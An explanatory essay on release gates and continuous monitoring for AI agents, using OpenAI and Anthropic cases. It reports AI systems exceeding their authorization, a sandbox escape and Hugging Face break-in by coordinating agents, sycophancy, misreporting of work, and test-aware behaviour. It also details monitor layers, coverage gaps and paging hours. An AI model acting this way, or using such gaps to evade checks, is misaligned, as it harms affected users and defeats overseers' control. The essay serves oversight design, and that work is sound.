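At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews two reports before a release, one on what the model can do and one on how well the safeguards work. The group assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject under the oversight of a board committee. The group cannot stop a release itself, so responsibility falls on the people who run the company, who also have the strongest commercial reasons to release.

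Mowshowitz would like many points at which someone can veto a model's training, use or release. He would include the board and members of the technical staff, so that the power to block is not limited to one level of management. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a law that would let regulators block commercial releases, as well as training and internal use, if they judged the risk unacceptable, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

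### Looking at the results together

In 2025, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, published guidelines for approving new versions of its driving software. Reviewers judge each version against several acceptance criteria, including cybersecurity and the predicted risk of collisions. They then consider the criteria together to decide whether the remaining risk is reasonable, because no single criterion is enough to determine that.

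Reviewers who consider all the measures together can find problems that checking each one separately would not reveal. Suppose the coding agent obeys 0.9% of planted instructions, its monitor misses 4.9% of violations, and the engineers now expect to give it twice as many tasks as planned. Each measure is within its limit, but the total expected damage may not be, so the reviewers would be right to hold the release and recalculate.

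The reviewers should not be able to use the joint review to excuse a failure. If a good monitor can make up for an agent that obeys too many planted instructions, the gate has become a weighted average again, with weights the reviewers set during the discussion. The laboratory can prevent this by holding the joint review only after all five conditions have passed, and by giving the reviewers the power to block but not to approve.

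### Publishing the reasons

OpenAI publishes its findings on severe risks with each major release. The evidence it cited for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, included a test based on the Hugging Face break-in. The test measured whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the intended scope. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its normal safeguards, went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

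A reported violation rate of 0% means more if the reader knows how many cases were tested. By the rule of three, no violations in 50 independent cases means the true rate is probably below 6%, while none in 5,000 means it is probably below 0.06%. A published decision should therefore give the size of each test, its limit, and the date when the developer set that limit. It should also list failed attempts, vetoes and overrides. The test tasks are better kept private, because later models might train on them.

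Outsiders also need a way to check what the company publishes. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that staff from four safety and research organizations would become "embedded assessors". Critics told NPR that this fell well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the organizations seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

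Access to staff conversations matters in a release decision because test results cover only what somebody thought to test. A tester who feels uneasy about a model is more likely to mention the concern to a colleague than to put it in a report.

### Releasing in stages

A developer does not have to make the whole decision at once. OpenAI's safety reviews divide it into three stages:

| Stage | What the model can reach | Safeguards that OpenAI relies on most |
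|---|---|---|
| Research | Closed environments, with no live internet during frontier training | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Internal use | The wider internet, Slack, code and internal systems, as staff allow | Alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring |
| External use | The work of outside people and organizations | Alignment and system-level controls |

Alignment here means how reliably the model acts as people intend. It matters more once staff connect the model to their code and messages, because it then has many more ways to do damage. At that stage, OpenAI watches especially for attempts to get around restrictions or send sensitive data elsewhere without authorization.

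The conditions at each gate should change accordingly. In the research stage, the invented laboratory could tolerate an agent that exceeds its authorization in 1 of 100 tasks, provided everything the agent reaches is simulated, but it would need strong evidence that the sandbox contains the agent. Before internal use, the laboratory has to lower the limit on how often the agent exceeds its authorization, because the sandbox will no longer contain its mistakes.

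At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are enough for the model's abilities and access. This is looser than requiring every measure to pass, because a strong protection might compensate for a weak one. The company also bases its decisions on much more than scores from fixed tests, including observations from training and internal use. This other evidence can be a good reason to withhold a model that scored well, but without fixed minimums, the company could also use it to justify releasing one that scored badly.

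Internal use needs its own gate because a model can do harm before the public sees it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that insiders might misuse a powerful model, the model might misbehave, and someone might steal it even if the company only stores it. OpenAI applied this idea to GPT-6 Astra, which had to pass an alignment test before internal deployment and went through a restricted period before staff could use it as a coding agent.

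Developers can also divide the external stage. OpenAI planned to give a group of testers access to GPT-6 Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities first, and then extend that access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. Other users would get the model without those abilities.

How much the laboratory can learn from a stage depends on how much people use the model. If 20 of its engineers each give the agent 15 tasks a day, they will have 3,000 tasks after ten working days, enough to support the limit of 1 in 1,000 if none contains a violation. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would take 100 working days at the same rate. The laboratory should therefore end a stage after a set number of tasks rather than simply on a set date.

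Even a long trial gives little evidence of how the agent handles planted instructions, because the engineers are not trying to attack it. OpenAI also warns that what it learns from internal use may not apply elsewhere, because that use reflects how its own researchers work. But a trial can reveal failures that nobody had thought to test for, as OpenAI found in July 2026 with its long-running model.

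### A fixed wait before internal use

In November 2026 Anna Wang proposed a fixed waiting period before a company starts using a new model internally. Anthropic announced a narrower rule that month. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable, according to The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt.

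A fixed wait is attractive because nobody has to judge whether the model seems dangerous enough to justify one, and a team under pressure cannot shorten it by arguing that the early results look good. But time alone is weak evidence of safety, because an unsafe model can also complete a 14-day wait. The invented laboratory could add a wait to its gate as a sixth condition, so that the agent goes online only after completing the wait and passing the tests.

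The laboratory would first have to decide when the 14-day wait begins. Developers often keep adjusting a model after the main training run. If every adjustment restarts the count, the wait may never end, but if no adjustment restarts it, the laboratory may spend the 14 days testing a model that it then replaces. Counting from the day the laboratory freezes the version would solve both problems.

The length of the wait is also hard to choose. If a company trains a new frontier model every two months, a 14-day wait takes up almost a quarter of the time before the next one arrives. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Under that rule, a company training a model every two months would already have a successor to each model by the time it could use that model to build new ones. Its AI-assisted research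 would always run at least one generation behind. Supporters of the rule may want that, but it would slow the company far more than a two-week wait.

Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic keeps to its wait, and that the company decides which work counts as safety research. The second problem is harder to fix because the same research can serve both purposes. A better method for finding errors in a model's reasoning, for example, might help a safety team catch deception and help another team train a stronger model. A company could reduce the ambiguity by listing the exempt projects before the wait begins and letting an outside assessor see which projects use the model.

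When a company waits matters as much as how long it waits. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying public release unless the company also delays development and internal use. Otherwise the company can keep using its strongest model to build the next one while everyone else sees only an older model. Waiting before internal use avoids this problem, but it also keeps the model from staff who could use it to find security holes.

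### GPT-6.1 Astra: better at persisting, worse at staying in scope

OpenAI aimed to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, about a month after GPT-6 Astra, Digital Trends reports. In late September it announced that it would not. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, and Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorization, or on telling users what work it had done.

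Earlier models sometimes gave up before finishing a task, which OpenAI calls laziness. GPT-6.1 Astra did this less often. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and persisting when a task gets difficult. For example, an agent trained never to give up may look for a way into a locked folder. The same training can therefore make an agent more useful and more likely to exceed its authorization.

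A weighted score could have hidden the problem, since better persistence might have offset worse behaviour. But a gate that tests only for violations would easily pass an agent that gives up at the first difficulty, because such an agent would almost never exceed its authorization, even though it would not be much use. The invented laboratory should therefore record how many tasks the agent completes, and check that violations have not fallen only because the agent is trying less.

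OpenAI planned to investigate the causes of the regression and continue training from the same base model. Mowshowitz praised the decision and the publicity around it, and thought the company could skip a release without much harm because a new one arrived every month. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if a delay left it without a competitive product for half a year.

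The decision also covered only public release. Jain said the company wants development to be safe internally as well, but has an "extremely high bar" when it ships a model to users. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* reported that OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally, and noted that most of the recent incidents had happened during internal evaluations rather than in customers' hands. When a model fails the gate for external release, the company should review its internal access too. If the model exceeds its scope too often to be released to customers, the company needs to explain why it is safe for staff, who may give it access to internal systems.

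### GPT-4o: good numbers and uneasy testers

In April 2025, OpenAI faced the opposite situation with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The test results looked good, but some people who tried the update thought something was wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened next.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward that had kept the model from being sycophantic (too eager to please). The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

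The results of OpenAI's fixed tests generally looked good, as did those of a trial with a small number of users. Expert testers also spent time talking to the new version, which the company informally calls a "vibe check". Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company decided that the good results from users outweighed the testers' unease, and released the update.

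The user trial was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that had rewarded the model in training. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, a more sycophantic model gets better ratings in both. The trial's favourable result was therefore much weaker evidence than it seemed.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the standing instructions that night, which reduced much of the harm, and on Monday began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A frozen version has to include the standing instructions, because changing them on Sunday was enough to alter the model's behaviour noticeably.

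OpenAI then changed its launch rules. Previously, the tests that could block a release had mostly concerned harm by malicious users, while tests for deception and hallucination (stating false things as fact) mainly tracked progress. The company promised to treat problems with deception, hallucination, reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence came from people's impressions and the user trials looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates and their known limitations.

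The GPT-6.1 Astra decision was consistent with this promise, because a model that misreports its work to users is deceiving them. But the 2025 rules don't specify who decides when testers' judgment conflicts with the quantitative results, or how much unease is enough to stop a launch. If every doubt could stop one, a company would release almost nothing, and testers might start keeping minor doubts to themselves.

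In the earlier example, 4 unsafe agents and 18 safe ones pass the numerical tests. If expert testers could veto a release, and objected to half of the unsafe agents and a tenth of the safe ones, the laboratory would release 2 unsafe agents and about 16 safe ones. The unsafe share would fall from 18% to 11%, but about two safe agents would be delayed. A veto can therefore be useful even when the testers are rather unreliable, provided they notice problems that the tests miss.

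The laboratory could ask each of its ten testers, before they see any scores, whether they would release the agent and why. If two or more say no, the laboratory would delay the release while somebody reads more transcripts and, where possible, turns the complaints into tests. A complaint like "it felt off" would then lead to a specific investigation instead of a debate about whether one person's impression outweighs good scores.

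### Feeding the gate cases it must reject

A gate may never have blocked an agent because every agent was safe, or because the gate is broken. One way to find out is to test it with agents it should reject.

Soni does this for a gate that checks permissions. In the system, an agent may act on the outside world only with a single-use digital token, which the gate issues after approving that particular action. Soni built a simplified model of this process and had a program check all 291 states it could reach. None of them broke the rules. Soni then deliberately broke the model in three ways and ran the same program:

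| Deliberate fault | Steps in the shortest example the program found |
|---|---|
| An action goes ahead without a token | 4 |
| A part of the system keeps acting after a halt | 8 |
| An action reuses an old token | 5 |

Soni describes keeping these broken models in the permanent set of tests, so that a later change fails if it stops the checking program from detecting such faults.

The invented laboratory can test its release software in a similar way. Each of its five measures can pass, fail or have no result, which makes 3⁵ = 243 combinations. The gate should open for only one of them, the one in which all five measures pass. A short program can try all 243 in an instant, and would find the earlier mistake of treating a missing halt drill as good enough.

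That checks the logic but not the measurements. To check the measurements, staff can instruct a copy of the agent to exceed its authorization in 1 of every 50 tasks and submit it to the gate under an ordinary name. In 10,510 tasks it should commit about 210 violations, far more than the five allowed. If the gate passes this agent, the gate has a serious fault. A grading program that misses half of the violations would still count about 105 and block the agent, so staff should also compare the count with the number they expected. They should also submit an agent that ought to pass, because a gate that rejects every agent would succeed in every test that uses a bad one.

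Past incidents provide more realistic test cases. OpenAI replayed recorded activity from the Hugging Face break-in through its new monitoring system, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox. Business Today reports that the alert came at a point more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face in the original incident. OpenAI also checks new models against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) found in earlier testing. A replay is easier to pass than a new attack because the engineers have studied the incident and may have designed the monitor to catch it.

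Putting a deliberately flawed model through the release tests can also expose a missing condition. If OpenAI had done this with a sycophantic model in early 2025, it would have found that none of its launch tests was designed to catch sycophancy, and the user trial might even have favoured the model. Someone would have had to think of trying sycophancy, but staff had already discussed that risk.

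### Letting the system tighten its own limits

A laboratory may want software to adjust a gate as new evidence arrives. Soni lets the system make its own rules stricter automatically, but requires a person to approve any change that loosens them. In one demonstration, after evidence of near misses, the system lowered its threshold for notifying a person from a risk score of 0.80 to 0.59, so it sent notifications about more actions.

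The system can propose changes only to its policy rules and has no way to express a change to the tests applied to its proposals. Each proposal must include a prediction of its effects, and the software rejects the proposal if the prediction is wrong. The software also determines whether a change makes the rules stricter, rather than relying on the proposal's description.

For a release gate, a change is stricter if every agent that passes under the new rules would also have passed under the old ones. In set notation:

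agents allowed by the new rules ⊆ agents allowed by the old rules

Lowering the authorization limit from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 meets this definition. The change would no longer meet it if the limit on planted instructions also rose from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100, because an agent that obeys 1.5 in 100 could then pass. A person would have to approve this combined change, even if the system calculated that it reduced the total risk. Replacing the staged violations with easier ones would also need approval, because it makes the 95% requirement easier to meet even though the number stays the same.

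If software can tighten limits but not loosen them, and people rarely review the limits, mistakes accumulate until hardly any agent can pass. Staff may then get used to overriding the gate, which would be worse than a slightly looser gate. The laboratory should review each automatic change within a few weeks and either confirm it or reverse it for a stated reason.

Soni's results are encouraging for a narrow kind of rule. They come from one author testing their own system, and the exhaustive check covers a small model of the permission process but not the learned component that assigns risk scores. If that component gives a dangerous action a score of 0.1, lowering the notification limit to 0.59 makes no difference.

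## How continuous monitoring differs from tests at fixed points

The gate's tests are over before the agent goes online. The laboratory runs them at a set moment on one saved version of the agent, which makes them fixed-point evaluations. Continuous monitoring measures a model's behaviour for as long as it is training or in use. The two methods give different evidence:

| | Tests at a fixed point | Continuous monitoring |
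|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | As many as the laboratory will pay for | Every task the agent does |
| Realism | An imitation of work, which the agent may recognize | Real work |
| Rare situations | Staff can create them | Staff have to wait for them |
| Changes after the test | Invisible until the next test | Visible, if the monitor recognizes them |
| Delay before staff notice a problem | None, because the result comes before release | Minutes, days or longer |
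| Computing cost | One payment for each version | Grows with use |
| Privacy | Invented data is enough | The monitor reads people's real work |
| Harm by the time staff find out | None, if the sandbox holds | Possibly done already |

### What each method can see

Suppose the agent does something disastrous in 1 of 100,000 tasks. The laboratory's longest test, with 10,510 tasks, has about a 10% chance of including at least one such case. A year of use, with 50,000 tasks, has a 39% chance. A developer whose customers run 10 million tasks a year should expect about 100 cases, so it will probably learn of the problem from use, however carefully it tested.

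Tests work better than continuous monitoring when the danger depends on an unusual situation that staff can create. The laboratory can write a thousand web pages containing planted instructions, while its engineers might not come across that many in months. OpenAI's auditor agents also adjust the tasks as they go, based on how the model responds.

Monitoring can reveal that an agent has become more dangerous even though nobody has changed it. Suppose an agent exceeds its authorization in 2 of 10,000 programming tasks but in 50 of 10,000 server-maintenance tasks. If maintenance makes up 2% of the test tasks and the rest are programming, the overall rate is about 3 in 10,000, within the limit of 10 in 10,000. If engineers later increase maintenance to 30% of the agent's work, the rate rises to about 16 in 10,000, which exceeds the limit.

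A more realistic test would help, but *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) explains why no test can be conclusive. Every test environment simplifies the world, and some conditions that affect the result are unknown at the time of testing or arise only after release. Testing can narrow the gap between the test environment and the world but cannot certify that no gap remains.

In real use, people also react when something goes wrong. OpenAI has used reasoning models to look for subtle signs in users' replies that a model failed them, including failures the users had not noticed themselves. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation for possible harm just after it responds. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. With Claude Fable 5, the method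 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Since June 2026, it has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

Fixed tests are usually better than monitoring for comparing two versions of an agent because both versions do the same tasks. In actual use, engineers may trust the newer version with harder work, so a higher violation rate would not necessarily mean it behaves worse.

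The computing needed for monitoring also grows with the number of tasks, unlike the computing needed for a fixed test. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that monitoring takes 20% extra computing, Help Net Security reported. At that rate, a year of monitoring takes the invented laboratory as much computing as 10,000 tasks, slightly less than its longest test. A developer with 10 million tasks a year would use about 190 times as much computing on monitoring as on the same test. The 20% is an overall figure that varies between workloads, and it doesn't include the wages of the people who answer the alerts.

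### Finding out in time

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for outside developers, explains that the company's monitor reviews an agent's actions while the agent keeps working. An action may be complete before the monitor flags it, and stopping the conversation does not undo it, so OpenAI tells developers to keep requiring a person's approval for consequential actions.

The laboratory's limits for its coding agent don't account for this delay. Staff calculated the authorization limit by assuming that a violation does no damage if the monitor catches it. They also set the 60-second halt limit to stop the agent before it could copy the main code repository to an outside server, but the 60 seconds begin only when someone orders the halt. If the monitor takes 30 minutes to raise an alert, the agent will have finished copying long before then. The laboratory needs a limit on the total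 time from violation to halt, or a control that holds large uploads until a person approves them.

Privacy protections can weaken monitoring further. OpenAI monitors some customers' use of its most capable models but does not routinely pass flagged cases to its own human reviewers, according to Diario TI. It also honours agreements not to retain certain customers' data, which can leave the monitor with less context. A monitor that catches 95% of violations among a developer's own staff may therefore catch fewer among customers.

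### Evidence that models behave differently in tests

OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen (November 3, 2026), compared how models behave in tests and in real use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), Hsu and Arnesen tested whether six models respected warnings when acting as agents, then found comparable situations in anonymized records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

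The models also often recognized the test, mentioning an evaluation in their written reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test attempts, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. But their success depended more on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded in 61.3% of the attempts where they guessed the purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% of those where they mistook it for a test of resisting planted instructions, which would be a reason to ignore a warning. The overall success rate was 46.1%.

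On those figures, a model that guesses right half the time would score 42%. If the purpose became more obvious and the model guessed right 80% of the time, its score would rise to 54% with no change in how it treats warnings at work. This assumes that the guesses caused the difference, which the comparison cannot prove because the researchers did not assign the guesses at random. Hsu and Arnesen also caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately, and that six models are a small sample.

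An independent study, *SayDo* (2026), found the opposite pattern. It tests whether models act safely in tasks that range from chat to controlling a robot. Where their reasoning was visible, the models appeared to suspect a test in 19% of single-reply episodes and 6% of episodes in which they controlled a robot step by step. All three models with downloadable weights acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which accounted for most of the suspicion, acted unsafely 24% of the time when it suspected a test and 39% of the time when it did not.

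A blatant hazard might make a model suspect a test and also be easier to refuse, without the suspicion causing the refusal. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on work at Apollo Research, reported more direct evidence that suspicion affects behaviour. Removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it.

The size of the distortion depends on how often the model suspects it is being tested. Suppose DeepSeek's figures reflect a real effect and the model never suspects a test in real use, where it is unsafe 39% of the time. The measured rate would be 36% if it suspected a fifth of the tests, and 27% if it suspected four-fifths.

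Recognizing a test does not always make a model more cautious, however. In one *SayDo* episode, the model recognized the simulation and considered that refusing might be correct. It then decided that it was probably expected to pour the liquid, and poured it. As in OpenAI's study, the model's guess about the purpose of the test affected its behaviour.

A laboratory can check its tests by comparing how often an agent mentions being tested during them and during real work. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this check for a model called Beam and reports similar rates except in jailbreak tests, where the model sometimes pointed out that the user was attempting a jailbreak. The check cannot detect unstated suspicion. *SayDo* found no sign of awareness of being tested in the reasoning summaries of Claude Fable 5.2, and the GPT models showed their reasoning too rarely for a reliable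 comparison.

### Testing on recorded work

A developer can make its tests more realistic by building them from records of real use. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues at OpenAI developed a method for this called deployment simulation (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). They take anonymized conversations that people had with an earlier model, cut each one off at a certain point, have the new model write the next response, and count how often it misbehaves.

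The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports results for four models in the GPT-5 series, based on about 1.3 million conversations. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed significantly between models, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time. Ordinary tests were right 54% of the time, little better than chance. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before seeing the real data, so they could not adjust the method to fit. The simulation also revealed that GPT-5.1 had used its browser tool as a calculator and told users that it had searched the web.

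The models showed signs of knowing they were being tested 100 to 1,000 times as often in ordinary alignment tests as in real use, but at most 2.6 times as often in the simulation.

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because the simulation must also supply the responses from their tools. OpenAI uses another model to generate these responses, drawing on a saved copy of the code and the original tool results. An inconsistent response can reveal that the environment is artificial. Recorded conversations also show only what people asked an older model to do, and people may ask a more capable model to do other things.

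Outside researchers usually have no access to private conversations, so OpenAI tried the method with WildChat, a public set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share. With this data, the method predicted the real rates of misbehaviour to within a factor of about three on average. That is accurate enough to find large problems, but too imprecise for a close decision. If the predicted rate is 1 in 2,000, the real rate could be about 1 in 670, which is above the laboratory's authorization limit.

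### OpenAI's four layers of monitoring

On October 29, 2026, the company published the design of its internal system in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The system spends little computing on most activity and more on whatever looks suspicious:

| Layer | What does the checking | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes, which are small, cheap classifiers | Patterns in the model's internal activity |
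| 1 | A reviewing model | Recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools |
| 2 | An investigating agent | The wider history of the case, using code in an isolated environment if needed |
| 3 | An automated investigation, for sensitive work | Whether the agent's record agrees with network logs and other system data |

OpenAI sets the probes to catch as much as possible, even if that means more false alarms. It also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. NDTV Profit reports that the most advanced reinforcement learning runs and all internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go to the reviewing model. The model checks this work at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarizes its earlier work, and OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

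The investigating agents are split into security investigators, which look for cases that need a quick response, such as a sandbox escape, and alignment investigators, which look for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger.

The check against system logs is valuable because the other layers depend heavily on the model's own record of what it thinks, writes and does. A reviewer may believe an agent's false account of its work, but a network log can still show a connection that the agent never mentioned. This reduces the risk that a single cause misleads every layer at once.

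### What the random 5% makes it possible to estimate

Staff can count the violations a monitor finds, but they need other evidence, such as the random sample, to estimate how many it misses. Suppose the probes screen a million agent sessions, flag 50,000 and pass the other 950,000. The reviewing model examines the flagged sessions and a random 47,500 of the rest, so the sample nearly doubles its work. It confirms 3,420 violations among the flagged sessions and finds 19 in the sample.

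The sample is one-twentieth of what the probes passed, so they probably missed about 19 × 20 = 380 violations. The share they caught is therefore:

3,420 / (3,420 + 380) = 90%

Because the sample contained only 19 violations, luck affects the estimate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 85% to 94%.

Staged violations also give a catch rate, but only for the kinds staff thought to stage, while the sample covers whatever agents actually do. According to Diario TI, OpenAI reviews the sample because it is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

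A small laboratory learns much less from reviewing 5% of what the probes pass. If the probes have missed 58 violations, a 5% sample has about a 5% chance of containing none of them (0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 0.05). The authorization limit allows only 50 violations in a year of 50,000 tasks, so finding no violations in the sample could not show that the agent was within the limit. If the laboratory reviewed half of what the probes pass and found no violations, it could be about 95% confident that the probes had missed no more than about four.

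If the reviewing model misses the same subtle violations as the probes, they will go undetected in the sample and the estimated catch rate will be too high. The laboratory should therefore have people read part of the sample too.

The sample also excludes activity that never reaches the monitor. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, tested OpenAI's monitoring in July and August 2026. According to Diario TI, they examined the version in place before the expansion and found that about 10% of the Codex traffic it should have covered between May and July may have gone unreviewed. A monitor that catches 95% of violations in the work it reviews, but reviews only 90% of the work, catches 85.5% overall, well below the invented laboratory's requirement. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses the testers found and is still working on one.

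monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that independent evaluators working inside a company check coverage separately from the ability to detect misbehaviour. The invented laboratory can make a similar check by comparing the number of tasks in its server logs with the number the monitor reviewed.

### The Hugging Face break-in began during a test

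The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began during a fixed-point evaluation. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. OpenAI's monitors for misbehaviour were not running on that evaluation.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days by AI agents that had escaped their sandbox. The agents coordinated it on a message board that nobody had authorized. According to Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines between July 11 and 13. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, eight days after the break-in began. It told Hugging Face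 the next day and disclosed the incident on July 21.

A developer may need to remove a model's refusals to find out what it can do, but can still keep running a monitor that only watches and raises alerts. OpenAI's technical report concludes that the company's production safeguards would have detected the activity as unsafe. An agent being tested is also in use, so the laboratory should monitor it as closely as one doing real work.

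### What a replay can and cannot show

In the replay mentioned earlier, OpenAI's new monitoring system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes the alert would have given its staff time to intervene before the models reached outside services, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

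The replay is good evidence that the system can recognize this attack from the attack's records early enough to be useful. It also tests the system on a real attack, which may be messier than any that staff would stage.

But the replay is a single case, and a monitor that catches only 5% of attacks would have a 5% chance of catching any one of them. The evidence is weaker still because OpenAI had already studied the incident, and nobody has published an independent check of the replay. OpenAI's detection of a live escape within 15 minutes in September is better evidence that it can handle a case it had not seen. OpenAI also tests its monitors on simulated attacks, but it did not publish the catch rates in its October account.

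A recording also stays the same however staff respond. If staff had blocked one agent's connection, the other agents might have tried something else, which the replay cannot show. A recording of only the attack leaves out the false alarms that staff would have been dealing with at the same time.

High-priority security alerts typically reach OpenAI's staff within 15 minutes when paging is on, NDTV Profit reports. But there are too many false alarms to keep paging on around the clock for all work. According to Diario TI, OpenAI pages people at any hour only for frontier training. For most other work it pages them only during office hours, and for internal Codex traffic it has switched paging off. The break-in at Hugging Face began on a Saturday, July 11. When paging is limited to office hours, a warning late on a Friday could wait until Monday, unless the system pauses the agents automatically,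 which it can do for some critical alerts.

A more demanding replay would use incidents the monitor's engineers have never seen. Staff could mix the recordings into a week of ordinary activity without telling the people on duty, then measure how long those people take to order a halt.

### Feeding live findings back into the gate

When monitoring reveals a new kind of failure, the laboratory should confirm it and then write tests for it. This worked for the long-running model whose access OpenAI paused in July 2026. OpenAI found that improving the model's results on tests derived from real incidents also made it behave more safely in use. The hypothetical laboratory could give its engineers half of the new cases to learn from and hold back the rest for testing at the gate. It should also stage the new failure to check that the monitor catches it again, since the monitor may have caught the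 first example by luck.

Live data can also correct the assumptions behind a threshold, such as the authorization limit. Suppose that after a year the agent has done 80,000 tasks, and the random sample suggests that the monitor misses 10%:

| | Assumption before release | Finding after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per year | 50,000 | 80,000 |
| Violations the monitor misses | 5% | 10% |
| Missed violations that do serious damage | 2% | 2% (no new evidence) |
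| Rate at which expected damage reaches $100,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,600 |
| Limit with a twofold margin | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 3,200 |

The next version of the agent has to meet the new limit, and showing that it does takes about 9,600 tasks without a violation instead of 2,995. If some violations do damage before staff can stop them, the limit should be lower still.

The laboratory also has to reconsider the agent already online. If the monitor found 32 violations and missed 10% of the total, the true number is about 36, or 4.4 in 10,000 tasks. That is within the original limit but outside the new one. Expected damage is about $71,000 a year, which is still tolerable but leaves less than the intended twofold margin. The laboratory could restore the margin by improving the monitor or by giving the agent fewer tasks.

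The laboratory would learn more by reading the 32 cases and adding similar tasks to the test than by using the same data to adjust its test limit. If the agent committed 2 violations in 10,510 test tasks, its rate in use is about 2.3 times its rate in the test. Dividing the limit by 2.3 would be unreliable, because with only two violations in the test, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 20.

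Few recorded violations in a year are a weaker reason to loosen a limit than many are to tighten it, because the monitor may have missed some. Before loosening a limit, staff should check the monitor's coverage and the results of the random sample.

Using a monitor's findings in training requires more care than using them in testing. OpenAI has observed the effect described earlier, in which penalizing suspicious reasoning during training teaches a model to hide its misconduct. So when a training example triggers one of its misalignment monitors, the company keeps the example in training and leaves the reward unchanged. The invented laboratory can similarly turn a violation into a new test, or fix the faulty task that encouraged it, without rewarding the agent for evading the monitor.

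## Setting alarm rules for measures watched all the time

Suppose the coding agent has gone online, and every evening a program uses the same 5% test to check whether it has exceeded its authorization in more than 1 in 1,000 tasks so far. An agent exactly at the limit has about a 5% chance of failing on any given evening, but with repeated testing it will probably fail eventually by chance. The laboratory will then stop an agent that has not changed (a spurious halt).

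At the gate, the laboratory assumed that the agent was outside a limit until the tests showed otherwise. An alarm rule starts by assuming that the agent is within the limit, and the alarm goes off when the results make that hard to believe. A quiet alarm is therefore weak evidence of safety when there is little data. To judge an alarm rule, the laboratory needs to know how often it gives false alarms and how long it takes to go off after the true violation rate rises.

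### How repeated tests produce false alarms

Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the effect of repeated testing in 1969. In their main example, normally distributed data arrive in equal batches, and after each batch somebody runs a 5% test on all the data so far. The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* and the article *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* report their results:

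| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14.2% |
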